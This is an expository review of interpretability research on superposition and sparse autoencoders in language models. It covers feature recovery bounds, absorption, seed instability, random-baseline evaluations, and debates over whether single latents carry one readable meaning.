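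Trying every possible set of five would take far too long. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that one can instead find the list with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit, which a computer can do efficiently. This list is exactly the right one if the weights are suitably random and the number of measurements is at least a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of unknowns and k the number that are not zero. The formula takes this form roughly because there are about (m/k)^k ways to choose which k numbers are not zero, and the logarithm of this is k log(m/k).

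The three features in the plane show how the search improves on the ReLU readout. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount c to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. When features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, every code of the form (1 + c, 1 + c, c) reproduces the activation. If strengths can't be negative, the code with the smallest total has c = 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 0), where ReLU returned (0.5, 0.5, 0).

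The guarantee depends on both the search and the directions, because different sparse codes must produce clearly different activations. Random directions almost always meet this condition, but a trained network's directions may not.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Searching for the sparsest code is a nonlinear operation, unlike the weighted sum that a dense probe computes. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that these are two claims:

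- Linear representation: the activation x is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
- Linear accessibility: each feature has a fixed probe b_i, and b_i·x is within some error ε of the feature's strength for every combination of up to k active features.

The first can hold without the second, as it does in the plane. A perfect linear probe for feature 1 would have to be perpendicular to both w_2 and w_3, but no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both.

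With enough dimensions, linear accessibility is possible even for a very large number of features. Garg and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Give every feature a random direction of length 1, and use the same direction as its probe.
2. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the interference from k active features, each with a strength of at most 1, adds up to no more than ε.
3. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is about √(log m / d).
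4. For this to be below ε/k, d must be about k² log m / ε².

They also proved that no other arrangement can do much better. If d is too small, some probe overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so an input with only k of these features active produces an error above ε. At a fixed error, d must therefore be at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change how this bound grows.

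Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, worked out an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once:

| Kind of recovery | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) | about 920 |
| Linear | (k²/log k) × log(m/k) | about 20,000 |

A typical language model's activation has 4,096 entries, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. This comparison is rough because it sets the unknown constants in the formulas to 1.

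The linear figure is also a worst-case guarantee, covering every possible combination of 100 features. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) considered a typical combination instead. With random directions, linear readout then succeeds with high probability if d is on the order of k log m, so doubling the number of active features doubles the required dimensions instead of roughly quadrupling them. With constants included, Vompa's formula requires about 15,300 dimensions in the same example to keep every error below 0.5 with 99% probability.

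The same example shows why a single probe can work well even when a layer has too many features to read them all linearly. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features of strength 1, the interference in any one reading behaves like random noise with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If a probe's detection threshold is 0.5, it gives a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs. That is excellent for one concept, but a million features would produce about 700 false alarms per input, compared with 100 features that are present.

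An SAE's decoder assumes only that features are represented linearly, but a standard encoder calculates each latent from one weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, so the limits on linear readout apply to the encoder. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle decode features nonlinearly over several steps, and could therefore use features packed too densely for an SAE's encoder to read.

Dense packing also weakens one of the founders' arguments for linearity, that the next layer can read a linear feature in a single step, because this is true only of accessible features. But the next layer doesn't need to read every feature, since a layer with 10,000 neurons can apply only 10,000 probes.

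### Evidence from real networks

Refuting superposition in a language model would require listing every feature in each layer and finding that no layer has more features than dimensions. Nobody can do this, because researchers have no complete list of any layer's features and no agreed rule for counting them. Superposition is therefore much harder to refute than to support, so it matters whether the supporting evidence could have come out differently.

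Polysemantic neurons could have a cause other than superposition, such as orthogonal features that are rotated relative to the neurons. Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, because random initial weights can cause one neuron to represent several features even when there are more neurons than features.

Another argument is that language models store information about far more things than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed that models have information about people, including some of the researchers, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. But a layer can distinguish many things without a feature for each. Twenty features that are either on or off have more than a million combinations, enough to give each of a million people a separate code.

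Better evidence comes from how models improve as they get wider. The squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d on average, so if interference causes much of a model's error, the error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/d. Yizhou Liu and colleagues tested this on open language models in 2025 and found that the error fell in proportion to d^(−0.91 ± 0.04). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts the match but points out that it doesn't show that interference is the cause throughout the network. A stronger test would be to predict how the error changes when researchers alter the width or how often features occur.

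The most direct evidence for superposition is the large number of interpretable latents that SAEs find. But researchers choose the dictionary size, and seven interpretable latents, one for each day of the week, can come from a single circle in two dimensions. Counting latents as features assumes that the SAE has recovered the network's features, and researchers gave the SAE so many latents because they already expected superposition.

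Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reduced this problem with a measure that doesn't count every latent equally. They calculated each latent's share of the total activation over many inputs and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

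In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. In small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, the number of effective features was no greater than the number of neurons, so using an SAE doesn't guarantee a finding of superposition. In language models, the measure still depends on the SAE, and there is no known answer to check it against.

Bereska and colleagues also tested a prediction that others had drawn from superposition, that training a network to resist small malicious changes to its input should reduce superposition. As superposition formed in the toy models, such changes became more than three times as effective, because attackers could exploit the interference. The prediction held for hard tasks or small networks, but networks with capacity to spare became more robust while their number of effective features grew. This contradicts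 the general claim that superposition causes vulnerability, but not the claim that networks use superposition.

### The arrangement of the directions

Superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not which directions end up near each other. If features overlapped only for lack of space, any arrangement with equally low interference would do, and we could learn nothing about a feature from its neighbours. But SAE directions for related things tend to be similar, and the weekdays lie around their circle in calendar order.

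Even if an SAE reconstructed every activation exactly and every latent had an accurate description, the descriptions would not capture how the latents' directions relate to one another. Someone who had only the descriptions, and who assigned each latent a random direction nearly at right angles to the rest, would build a different space from the network's. That space would lack information such as the order of the days of the week, which later layers may depend on. The decoder matrix would restore this information, but only as a table of millions of numbers, which is hardly an explanation.

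One reply is that the data explain the arrangement. In the toy models, the network placed features that tended to occur together at right angles if it could and close together if it couldn't, and it tended to give opposing directions to features that never occurred together. Prieto and colleagues' circle of months, which formed from purely one-dimensional features, is a more striking case. So superposition combined with the statistics of the data can produce meaningful geometry. However, a million features have about 500 billion pairs, and an explanation that requires the correlation of every pair as an input leaves most of the structure unexplained.

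Features with similar directions also do not always interfere with each other. Take four vectors of length 1 at right angles, c_1, c_2, u and v. Let two features have the directions c_1 + 3u and c_2 + 3u, and let their probes be c_1 + 3v and c_2 + 3v. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, yet each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other's. Garg and colleagues used this construction to show that interference depends on the angle between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. The construction requires long vectors, and the effect disappears if every direction and probe has a length close to 1.

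A more radical possibility is that SAEs succeed because of the geometry of a network's activations, not because the network computes with the features they find. Suppose a network arranges passages by meaning, so that a passage about French cooking lies near others about France and others about food. An SAE would find latents for France and for food because the passages cluster that way, even if the network did not compute with either as a separate unit. The number of latents would then be no guide to the number of features. This remains only a possibility, since nobody has yet worked out a theory of that geometry to test against superposition.

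### The setbacks that bear on superposition

The poor results on practical tasks in 2024 and 2025 hardly tested superposition. A classifier built on latents can do worse than a dense probe whether or not a layer has more features than dimensions, and a probe for a single concept can still work well in a layer that does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who use the recovery bounds to defend sparse coding, are right that such failures are "not an indictment of the superposition hypothesis". By the same reasoning, good results on those tasks would have been only weak support for it.

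Two less publicised findings came closer to contradicting the core claim, though it is compatible with both. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic in networks without superposition. The other finding is that some SAE directions form clusters and ordered circles.

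## Sparsity as a means of recovering a model's features

When a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, countless dictionaries can reconstruct its activations, and nearly all of them are unrelated to the network's features. SAE training chooses among them by sparsity. This choice rests on the claim that if the true features are rarely active, then among all dictionaries of a given size that reconstruct the activations, the one that needs the fewest active latents has the true features as its directions.

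Recovery depends on both this claim being true and training finding that dictionary. Better training can help if an SAE misses the sparsest code, but not if the sparsest code doesn't correspond to the model's features.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

An example with three features in three-dimensional space shows why sparsity can work. Suppose exactly two features are active at a time, with varying strengths. Every activation then lies on one of three planes, one for each pair of features. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so its direction lies along the line where those two planes cross. Given enough activations, we can find the planes and use them to recover the features. If all three features were always active, the activations would fill the whole space, and any three independent directions would explain them equally well.

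A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it, apart from the order and lengths of its directions. In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that this is so for noiseless data with exactly k active features, under three conditions:

- No direction among any 2k of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two different sets of k features then never produce the same activation.
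- Every possible combination of k features occurs, at least k + 1 times each.
- The strengths vary enough that activations don't line up by coincidence.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and later proofs need fewer combinations. Nobody can check them for a language model, because nobody knows its features. The conditions also guarantee only that a unique answer exists. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, finding the sparsest dictionary is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE could miss that answer.

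Hierarchies break the second condition. Suppose a specific feature c occurs only together with a general feature p, as the word "short" occurs only together with the property of starting with S. Since every combination that contains c also contains p, replacing c with c plus some multiple of p leaves the activations in the same planes and larger subspaces. We therefore can't determine from the subspaces how much of p belongs in the direction for c.

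### Absorption

The sparsity objective determines how much of p to include in the specific feature's direction, but the amount is wrong. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors, and let the activation be p + c. The dictionary has one latent along p, for inputs where p occurs alone, and a second latent for the specific feature. The table shows the effect of including more of p in the second latent's direction, with each direction scaled to length 1.

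| Direction of the specific latent | Code for p + c | L0 | L1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 on the general latent, 1 on the specific | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c + 0.5p | 0.5 on the general latent, 1.12 on the specific | 2 | 1.62 | 0 |
| c + p | 0 on the general latent, 1.41 on the specific | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The merged latent reconstructs p + c as well as the two true features do, with lower L1 and L0. L1 also falls steadily from the first row to the last, so gradient descent can reach the last row in small steps. In that row, the general latent is active whenever p occurs, except when c occurs too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

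Four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions are enough to produce feature absorption. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty learned all four perfectly. When a specific feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only together with a general one, present on 25%, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. It still learned the two unrelated features perfectly.

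A merged latent fixes the ratio of p to c, so it fits less well when their strengths vary. In a version where the strength of p varied, the general latent remained weakly active as a correction. Its value was 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and it switched off when p fell to 0.75. Absorption also weakened but did not disappear when c occurred without p 5% of the time.

Merging lowers L0 as well as L1, so the fault does not depend on the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, and if merging frees one, the SAE can use it to reduce error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features, but their choice of L0 complicates the result. On average, 2.14 of the features they describe are active at a time, and the SAE could use only 2 latents. Merging reduces the number needed to 1.9, but without it this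 SAE was slightly too sparse, which is also known to mix features. A TopK SAE with latents to spare would gain nothing from merging, but SAEs trained on language models always leave some error that an extra latent can reduce.

The team looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the first letters of words, for which the right answers are known. One SAE from layer 3 has a main latent that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a dense probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction.

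The model was using that contribution. When the team switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less confident that the word starts with S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching the latent off had little effect. So the network represented "starts with S" on this word even though the SAE's latent for it did not activate.

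Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from the Gemma Scope collection, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They counted a case only if the letter latents were off and a single other latent had by far the largest effect, so they probably missed many. They distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. Splitting does little harm because a user who finds both latents can combine them. With absorption, a user would be unlikely to guess that the latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short".

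Absorption contradicts the claim that the sparsest accurate code is made of the true features. The calculation needs only linear features, one of which implies another. Such pairs are common; every greyhound is a dog, for example. Neither more data nor better optimisation would help, because the SAE's training objective favours the merged code. Researchers can change the objective, as they did with Matryoshka SAEs, but then they no longer rely on sparsity alone. Absorption does not contradict the weaker claim that sparsity recovers features that occur independently. Even in the toy hierarchy, the SAE learned the direction of p exactly, and its only errors were in detecting when p was present.

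### Coloured shapes and larger dictionaries

Merging features can reduce the number of active latents even when neither feature implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with an example from an earlier essay. A network has six features, three for colours and three for shapes, and each input has one colour and one shape. An SAE with one latent per feature needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one active latent.

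A six-latent dictionary has no room for all nine combinations, so it may learn the true features. The larger dictionary has room for the combinations, and sparsity favours learning them. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 combinations to learn instead of the 20 true features. This casts doubt on the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features. As Gao and colleagues noted, such a dictionary needs only one active latent to represent any activation.

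Leask and colleagues tested the conjecture by asking whether SAEs find canonical units, a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a transferred latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary, it usually improved the reconstruction, so it carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Latents with close counterparts usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

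Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse where that phrase occurred. This confirms the common view that small dictionaries are incomplete. Their incompleteness would not be an objection to recovery if larger dictionaries only added the missing features.

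But larger dictionaries also seem to combine features that smaller ones keep separate. The team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs instead of on activations. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four items from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's items also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

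The meta-SAE is weaker evidence than the coloured shapes. It explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and an SAE will divide any input into parts. A network could have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for science and Germany, because related features often have similar directions. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that latents in large dictionaries are basic units, but it does not show that the network lacks such units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

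### Different seeds

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and matched the latents of different runs one to one. Many latents had no good match, which suggests that either the activations do not determine a single dictionary or training does not always find it.

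Two SAEs that disagree can't both contain the complete list of a network's features, so their disagreement contradicts total recovery. It is compatible with partial recovery, because two incomplete dictionaries could contain different selections of true features. To tell whether partial recovery has occurred, we need to know which latents change from run to run and what replaces them.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were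 unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The proportions depend on the type of SAE, as these figures for dictionaries of the same size show:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variation explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

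The old L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents and the worst reconstruction. But a reproducible latent is not necessarily a true feature, because absorption follows from the objective and we should expect it with every seed.

Unstable latents matter less to the network than their number suggests. They are active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often involve word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

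The unstable latents also have structure. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they span in one run fits the unstable latents of another run almost as well as it fits those of the first. SAEs from different runs seem to find the same region of the activation space but use different directions within it. An artificial example in 32 dimensions shows how this could happen. It has 80 features in general directions and another 20 in a single plane, with eight active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

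The theory of identifiability predicts this failure. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different sets of features in the plane can produce the same activation. An SAE can learn the plane, but the activations don't determine which 20 directions in it are the true features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in language models arises this way, but where it does, the SAE has recovered a subspace without recovering its features.

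A control experiment gives some evidence that stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still score well on automated tests of readability. But stability can't establish that the SAE correctly divided up what GPT-2 learned.

### More training data

SAEs might also disagree because they were trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same reference latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the proportion of shared latents for Gemma-2-2B.

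| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so two SAEs can perform alike while containing mostly different latents. The strict threshold matters because latents can be paired despite having little in common. At 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents already had the same counterpart by encoder and decoder. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, one latent was for medical topics and the other for mathematical expressions and code.

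More data brings an SAE closer to the reference, but not necessarily closer to the network. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but their proof assumes that the dictionary is identifiable, which is the point in dispute. Absorption did not reliably decrease with more data, as one would expect if the objective causes it. More data also did not remove the dependence on the seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%. So more training would remove some of the disagreement between SAEs, but not all of it.

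### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by choosing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and adding up an average of 20 at a time, with strengths close to 1. The features were linear, sparse and in superposition, as the programme assumes. They were also independent of one another, so there were no hierarchies to cause absorption. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number active at once.

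In one version, where all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. Of the 3,200 features, only three had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in a hundred, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in language models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE could miss so many features and still reconstruct fairly well because the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all occurrences.

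TopK's success in the first version shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other three SAEs failed because of how they learned. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative codes. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

The test has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, so the interference in a single reading has a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. Even if a standard encoder had the true directions, about 40 absent features would typically give a higher reading than a feature present at strength 1, so it would often select the wrong features. The same formula gives 0.26 for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Real activations could therefore be easier to decode in this respect, though they also have correlations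 and hierarchies that the test leaves out.

The results contradict the claim that sparse training recovers the features whenever the programme's assumptions about them hold. The three weaker designs failed to recover all the features even when every feature was equally common. TopK found nearly all of the features by sparsity alone, so the results are still compatible with the claim that sparsity identifies them.

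### Random baselines on language models

Real activations come with no list of true features, so researchers have relied on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could score well on them without learning the features. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder and biases learn.
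- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines what each latent responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, which may move only as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing would give 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

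| Version | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team also had one language model describe each latent from examples and another use the description to predict where the latent would be active. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the baselines match trained SAEs and that these measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

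"Match" overstates the results as a whole. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure, and the closest one differs from column to column. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three seeds each.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Probing and description depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time. The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any starting direction. But a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8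 with its starting direction can also reach 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 takes a great deal of learning. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows an overlap of about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

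The editing scores give the clearest support for their criticism of the measures. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variation and did no better than guessing at probing, but its editing score was 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. On that model, the measure could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a useless one.

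These experiments weaken the evidence for feature recovery but can't show that recovery fails. They show that good scores don't establish that an SAE has recovered a model's features, and most of the published evidence for recovery in language models had relied on that inference. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

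## Monosemanticity: one readable meaning for each latent

People can often describe an SAE's latents whether or not those latents match the network's features, so monosemanticity needs separate evidence. It is also independent of linearity and superposition. The arithmetic for adding and reading three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane is the same whether they stand for French, poetry and cooking or for intermediate values that mean nothing outside one calculation. In the second case, the layer has linear features in superposition, but nobody can tell from the text what they mean. Conversely, the small recurrent networks that stored sequences by size had variables with obvious meanings, such as the third symbol, but violated linear scaling. A layer with ten neurons, each detecting one digit, is readable without any superposition.

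### How researchers read a latent

To interpret a latent, researchers usually start by running the SAE over a large body of text and looking for what the passages that activate the latent most strongly have in common. This is quick, but it leaves out weaker activations and all the text on which the latent is inactive. Bricken and colleagues also wanted changing a latent to affect later layers in a way that fits its description. SAE training doesn't use these effects, so they provide an independent check.

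Nobody can read millions of latents by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one. They then score the description by how well a model given only that description can predict the latent's activity on new text. In the original version, which Steven Bills and colleagues designed for neurons in 2023, the model predicts the strength of activation at every token. This takes a lot of compute, so later versions give the model simpler tasks. In detection, the model only picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones where the latent is active.

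A latent may get a low score because it has no single meaning or because the model described it badly. A latent can also get a high score even if it often fails to activate when its concept is present.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Anthropic's interpretability team defines specificity as the probability that a concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. (Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall, and statisticians use "specificity" for something else.) Suppose that 1,000 of a million passages are about neuroscience and that a latent is active on 200 passages:

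| | About neuroscience | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 180 | 20 |
| Latent inactive | 820 | 998,980 |

The latent has a specificity of 90%, meaning that nine in ten of the passages that activate it are about neuroscience. Its sensitivity is only 18%, so it stays inactive on 82% of neuroscience passages. Someone who reads only the activating passages won't see these misses. An automated test that draws inactive passages at random will probably not find them either, since only about one in 1,200 inactive passages is about neuroscience. The probability that a passage is about neuroscience rises from 0.1% to 90% when the latent is active, but falls only to 0.082% when it is inactive.

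Templeton and colleagues chose four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet with straightforward meanings and measured their specificity. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0, for text unrelated to the description, to 3, for a clean match. Strong activations matched well, but weaker ones were less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, also responded to similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of this latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples creates false confidence. Even if a user ignores the weak activations, the SAE still uses them to reconstruct the network's activations, so the name would describe only part of what the latent contributes.

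Sensitivity was much worse. In July 2024, Anthropic's team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of the four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three latents were inactive on most of the passages that Claude rated as highly relevant, even though activity on a single token would have counted as a detection. The brain science latent missed a passage about nerve fibre growth, the transit latent missed one about tunnelling methods, and the tourist attractions latent missed one about Angkor Wat.

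Other latents detected these concepts better, but some had a different or unclear meaning. The latent that responded most to passages on brain science seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people, and the team couldn't interpret the latent that best detected transit. The team suggested that several latents might together represent a broad concept. They found latents that covered some of the gaps, but couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept this way.

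Low sensitivity can also result from a bad description. A latent named "brain sciences" might respond perfectly to popular books about the mind, and only its name would be too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. They examined 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves, so the new passages were a fair test.

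Most of the latents Tian and colleagues tested had high sensitivity, but the average fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. It also fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. The test excluded 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries because they rarely activated or stopped activating when the researchers shortened the text, so these averages may be too high. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

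The number of active latents also matters, though perhaps not in the same way for every SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased passages and checked whether the same latents of a TopK SAE stayed active. Among latents active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary size made little difference. A latent just above the top-k cutoff can drop out after a small change in wording. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6%.

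Tian and colleagues had found that a higher L0 slightly improved sensitivity. The results may disagree because Tian and colleagues mostly tested each latent on its strongest examples, whereas Huang and colleagues included weak activations near the cutoff. Huang and colleagues also raised the sensitivity of these latents by 8.8 percentage points by adding a training objective, with little loss in reconstruction quality, so at least part of the problem lies in the protective belt.

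### Smith's objections

All these measurements assume that each latent should match some concept. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questioned this assumption in an August 2024 essay. He criticized the strong feature hypothesis, which combines monosemanticity with the strong version of linearity. It holds that nearly everything a network represents lies along some direction and that a person can understand each of these directions separately. If so, a long enough list of latents would explain the whole network. Smith wasn't sure many researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but he thought plans to make a model safe by checking every feature depended on it.

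One of his counterexamples is a program that repeats an operation and counts the repetitions. The count is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A network could contain similar variables, and an SAE could isolate one perfectly. But researchers usually interpret latents from the text that activates them, and here that text might have nothing recognisable in common, so the latent would look meaningless even though it was correct.

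The best reply is that the count does have a single meaning, which researchers could discover by tracing how the network computes it and what it affects. This reply keeps the idea that each latent has one meaning but gives up the idea that people can understand a latent in isolation. A defender could add that a transformer has no loops within a single forward pass, so it may have few variables of this kind. That is a guess about what transformers compute, and reading the texts that activate a latent can't confirm it, because that method would miss the exceptions.

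Smith also doubted that there is any fact about which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a collection of breeds, and "greyhound" could be a simple concept or "dog" with details added. If there is no such fact, there is also no fact about whether a latent for dogs has one meaning or hundreds.

Smith accepts one reply, that monosemanticity can be a matter of degree. A latent for dogs is clearly more monosemantic than a neuron for cat faces and car fronts, however finely we divide up dogs. A more ambitious reply is that how the network handles dogs determines how finely to divide them, since its later layers either treat greyhounds differently from other dogs or don't. But they might do so for some tasks and not for others. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue more generally against looking for one true decomposition.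 Biologists explain living things in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on the question, and none is the only correct level. So we can say that one latent is more monosemantic than another, but we can't count meanings or tell when a list of them is complete.

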